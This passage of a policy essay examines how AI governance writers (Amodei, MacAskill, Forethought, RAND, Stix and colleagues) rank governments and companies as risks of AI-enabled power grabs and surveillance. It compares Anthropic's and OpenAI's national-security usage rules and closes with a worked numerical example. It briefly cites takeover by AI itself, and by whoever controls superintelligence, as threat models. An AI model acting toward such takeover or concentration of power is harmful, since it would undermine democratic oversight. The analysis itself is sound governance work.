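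He worries about actors with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression. The United States would come first on access alone. He puts China above it because China is autocratic, already runs a high-tech surveillance state, and is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He thinks the Chinese people would be the most likely victims.

Democracies normally have safeguards that stop the army and intelligence agencies from turning on the population. Amodei's American examples are the Fourth Amendment and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers to enforce the law. But like Forethought, he fears that a government could get around these safeguards once AI replaces most of the people it needs. He adds that they are already eroding in some democracies. He compares a democracy armed with AI to an immune system, which the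 body needs but which can also attack it.

Amodei's order seems right for abuse at home, since no American surveillance programme led to anything like the mass detentions in Xinjiang. But he is ranking threats that someone will seize or entrench power, so he leaves out much of what governments with a technological lead do to foreigners. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court's judges, for example, would not count.

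He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He entirely rules out mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda. He argues that the Fourth Amendment would probably not stop the American government from recording every conversation in a public place, and that AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support a new law against such abuses, or even a constitutional amendment.

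He is more willing to accept fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear about the weapons is again that too few people would have to cooperate to use them, so he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to help oversee them.

Amodei would allow democracies to do much more against autocracies than at home. He wants them to outmatch autocracies militarily, deny China advanced chips, and use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* concludes that he accepts abroad the same tools he rejects at home. This slightly overstates his position, since he also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI and would treat some large-scale surveillance as a crime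 against humanity.

Still, his rule gives foreigners little protection. Democracies have always spied on other countries, so more spying would not obviously make them resemble autocracies. The United States, for example, read Italy's diplomatic messages without becoming less democratic.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and sells to the American government. The Decoder notes that some of those sales go through Palantir, ICE's software supplier. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, have both accused Anthropic of spreading fear to bring about regulation that would suit it. These interests are a reason for caution about Amodei's decision to put China at the top of his list, since that view suits his company. They are less of a reason to doubt the rest of the list, because he had little to gain commercially by calling his own customer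 the second-greatest danger and AI companies the fourth.

### Judging the office instead of the country

Other writers pay more attention to the job a person holds than to their country. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) lists "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" as a danger alongside takeover by AI itself. He gives politicians and the heads of AI companies as examples of the people with the most power over how superintelligence develops. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups also treats any head of state as a possible threat.

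This lets an analyst recommend the same safeguard for every president or chief executive without first deciding which of them is trustworthy, and the safeguard still applies after an election. But the same office is more dangerous in some countries than in others, because an American president has to face courts and voters and China's leader does not. MacAskill partly accounts for this, since he wants data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries.

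Analysts who focus on takeovers can also miss routine abuse. The NSA's copying of telegrams was not an attempt to seize power, and it continued under presidents of both parties.

Some work on concentrated power looks mainly at companies. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that a company could keep its most capable AI for its own use and, unnoticed, gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. They recommend that companies tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do, and suggest the government could offer energy and better security in return.

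That would help if the company were the only danger. Stix and colleagues mention that companies might merge with a government project or come under partial state control, but do not pursue this. Under either arrangement, the agency receiving the reports might also be misusing the system, so it would be safer to send the reports to a legislature as well.

### A threat model built around foreign attackers

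*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, examined how AI companies could protect their models from theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the maker's limits. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security officials, then listed 38 methods of attack and estimated how feasible each was for five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The top level covers operations with the equivalent of about 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion.

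RAND says that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes "an attempt by a foreign nation" to steal the weights in secret. It warns that companies will find security significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. It does not name these countries, but the United States fits the description, given the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King.

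The RAND report uses American agencies as evidence of what a well-funded state can do. It cites a newspaper account of 231 American cyber operations in 2011 and a Pentagon budget of at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020 to show how large an attack could be. It does not point out that the same agencies operate in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

This choice is defensible in a study of theft, because the American government rarely needs to steal a model. It can buy access, get a court order or threaten to use the Defense Production Act, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. But better security would not help much against any of these, so a company that relied on this kind of threat model could spend heavily on security and still be unprepared for the most likely ways its own government would get hold of its AI.

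### Rules that apply to every customer

AI companies can avoid choosing between governments by writing rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of late November 2026, forbids all users from tracking people without their consent, even by analysing data that someone else has already collected. It also bans facial recognition, predictive policing, software for aiming weapons, and finding content for a government to censor. Users may not ask Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. These rules would prohibit most of what the police platform in Xinjiang did, as well as Lavender's scoring of suspected militants.

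But Anthropic can agree different terms with a government if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of letting selected agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence. Anthropic considers factors including the agency's legal powers and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces. The page says all other restrictions remain, including the bans on domestic surveillance, the design or use of weapons, and malicious cyber operations.

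Anthropic's published policy is a poor guide to what the company has actually agreed, and the public learned more about the government's terms from a lawsuit. According to Judge Lin's account of the dispute, the Pentagon's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations. That may be compatible with the page's statement on malicious cyber operations if Anthropic doesn't consider an operation ordered by the American government malicious, but a reader could not guess that from the page. The page also covers only models at the second of Anthropic's safety levels, and the company began releasing models at a stricter level in 2025.

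OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in 2026 and published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* later that year. The document acknowledges that giving powerful AI to "any government" risks concentrating power. In it, OpenAI calls the United States its "home jurisdiction" and expects to work with it and its allies, but says that being an ally is not enough to qualify a government as a partner. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight.

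OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance could still allow a good deal of government surveillance. OpenAI defines the term as a government's surveillance of its own population or other people within its jurisdiction. This protects immigrants in the United States as well as citizens, but not the foreigners abroad whom the NSA targets. The ban also applies to "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records had a court's authorisation and rules for searching the data, so it might have been acceptable. Gizmodo noticed a similar gap in an earlier OpenAI policy, which restricted "unauthorized monitoring" and so might have allowed legal monitoring.

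Another, stronger clause in OpenAI's principles rules out domestic use of AI to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights. That would cover the government's campaign against student protesters if the rulings against the campaign survive on appeal.

OpenAI does not require a person to approve every action a weapon system takes. People can decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where, and for how long. But they must exercise real judgment, and OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to a system or have too little time to check it. An officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male would presumably not meet the standard of real judgment.

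OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid ordinary customers from automating high-stakes decisions in national security, migration and law enforcement without human review. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, reports that customers also need OpenAI's approval before using its services for national security or intelligence work.

Universal rules are attractive because a company does not have to accuse any government. Once it grants exceptions, though, it has to decide privately which governments to trust. OpenAI plans to build up precedents from its decisions, as courts do, but promises to share them only within the company. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell whether it holds the American government to the same standard as others. OpenAI says that many of the most consequential questions belong to the democratic process and that it supports legislation, which would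 at least be public, on some of the riskiest military uses.

### Why analysts might count too little or too much

Secrecy is the best-supported reason to think that analysts undercount abuses by their own government. In 1970, the public record contained nothing about SHAMROCK or the CIA's plan to buy Crypto AG. Secrecy also hides foreign governments' abuses, but American intelligence agencies publish warnings about China's hackers and not about their own.

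There is some evidence that companies keep quiet to protect their business. Amodei writes that technology companies are reluctant to criticise the American government, and that many people told him Anthropic could be treated unfavourably for disagreeing with it. He replied that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking out. The government blacklisted Anthropic the next month. The courts disagree about whether this was retaliation for speech. Other companies now have a reason to be careful, though any claim that the blacklisting has made them say less is conjecture.

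The evidence about funding is weaker. RAND does much of its work for American government agencies, but private gifts paid for its study of model weights, so government money does not easily explain the study's focus on foreign attackers. Access to officials may matter more. RAND thanks Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Anne Neuberger, who was a White House cybersecurity official when the report came out. Such people know a great deal about foreign hackers but can say much less about American operations. This may have affected the report, though that is a guess.

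Security clearances and patriotism could have similar effects, since an analyst may fear losing her clearance or think well of her country. These are also guesses. An innocent explanation is that a security engineer can do something about foreign hackers but very little about a lawful order from Washington.

Analysts can also overcount their own government's misuse, because an American researcher can read court judgments, inspectors' reports and leaked documents about her government in her own language. Domestic politics may distort her judgment in either direction. In Pew surveys, Americans have for decades reported more trust in the federal government when their own party holds the White House. To check that she is judging the state and not its current president, an analyst could ask whether her estimate would change much if the other party had won the last presidential election.

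Nobody knows whether undercounting or overcounting has the larger effect. It would help if analysts at least wrote down an estimate of the risk from their own government, because leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has a 0.8 chance of leading in advanced AI and China has a 0.2 chance. Suppose also that the United States would have a 0.1 chance of committing a grave abuse if it led, and China would have a 0.5 chance if it led. The total risk is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.18. China contributes 0.10 of this and the United States 0.08, so a ranking like Amodei's would put China first.

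One policy, perhaps stricter chip controls, could shift 0.05 of the chance of leading from China to the United States. This would cut the total risk by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.02. Another policy, perhaps requiring warrants and independent inspectors, could halve the chance that the United States would abuse a lead. This would cut the total risk by 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. The domestic reform cuts the risk twice as much, even though China is more likely to abuse a lead, because the United States is much more likely to have one.

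The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, and each row of the table changes only one of them. In the last row, Chinese abuse has triple weight because it is more severe.

| Assumption | Total risk | Cut from moving 0.05 of the lead | Cut from halving the American chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Each country equally likely to lead | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
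| American chance of abuse is 0.02 | 0.116 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| American abuse left out | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Chinese abuse three times as bad | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Halving the American chance of abuse is the better policy as long as that chance is above about 0.056 and the other numbers keep their original values. Severity matters at least as much. If Chinese abuse would be more than 1.8 times as bad as American abuse, moving the lead becomes the better policy. Many people who favour a larger American lead believe the difference is far greater than that, because they expect Chinese abuse to include permanent rule over other countries. They may be right to favour a larger lead, but they should openly defend the claim about severity on which their conclusion depends. Someone who leaves out American abuse doesn't have to defend that claim, because domestic reform then appears worthless whatever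 the other numbers are.

Together, the two policies cut the risk by 0.0625, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, because an American lead reduces the risk more when the American government is less likely to abuse it. The example does not show which policy is easier to carry out, and an easy policy with a small effect may be better than a difficult one with a large effect.

The example also assumes that only the leading country can commit grave abuse. Amodei points out that even if no country could overpower the others, each could use AI to repress its own people. China did not have to lead the world in AI to build its police platform in Xinjiang, and a larger American lead would do little for the people there. The example therefore exaggerates how much shifting the lead would reduce abuse that governments commit at home. A warrant requirement would protect Americans whichever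 country was ahead.
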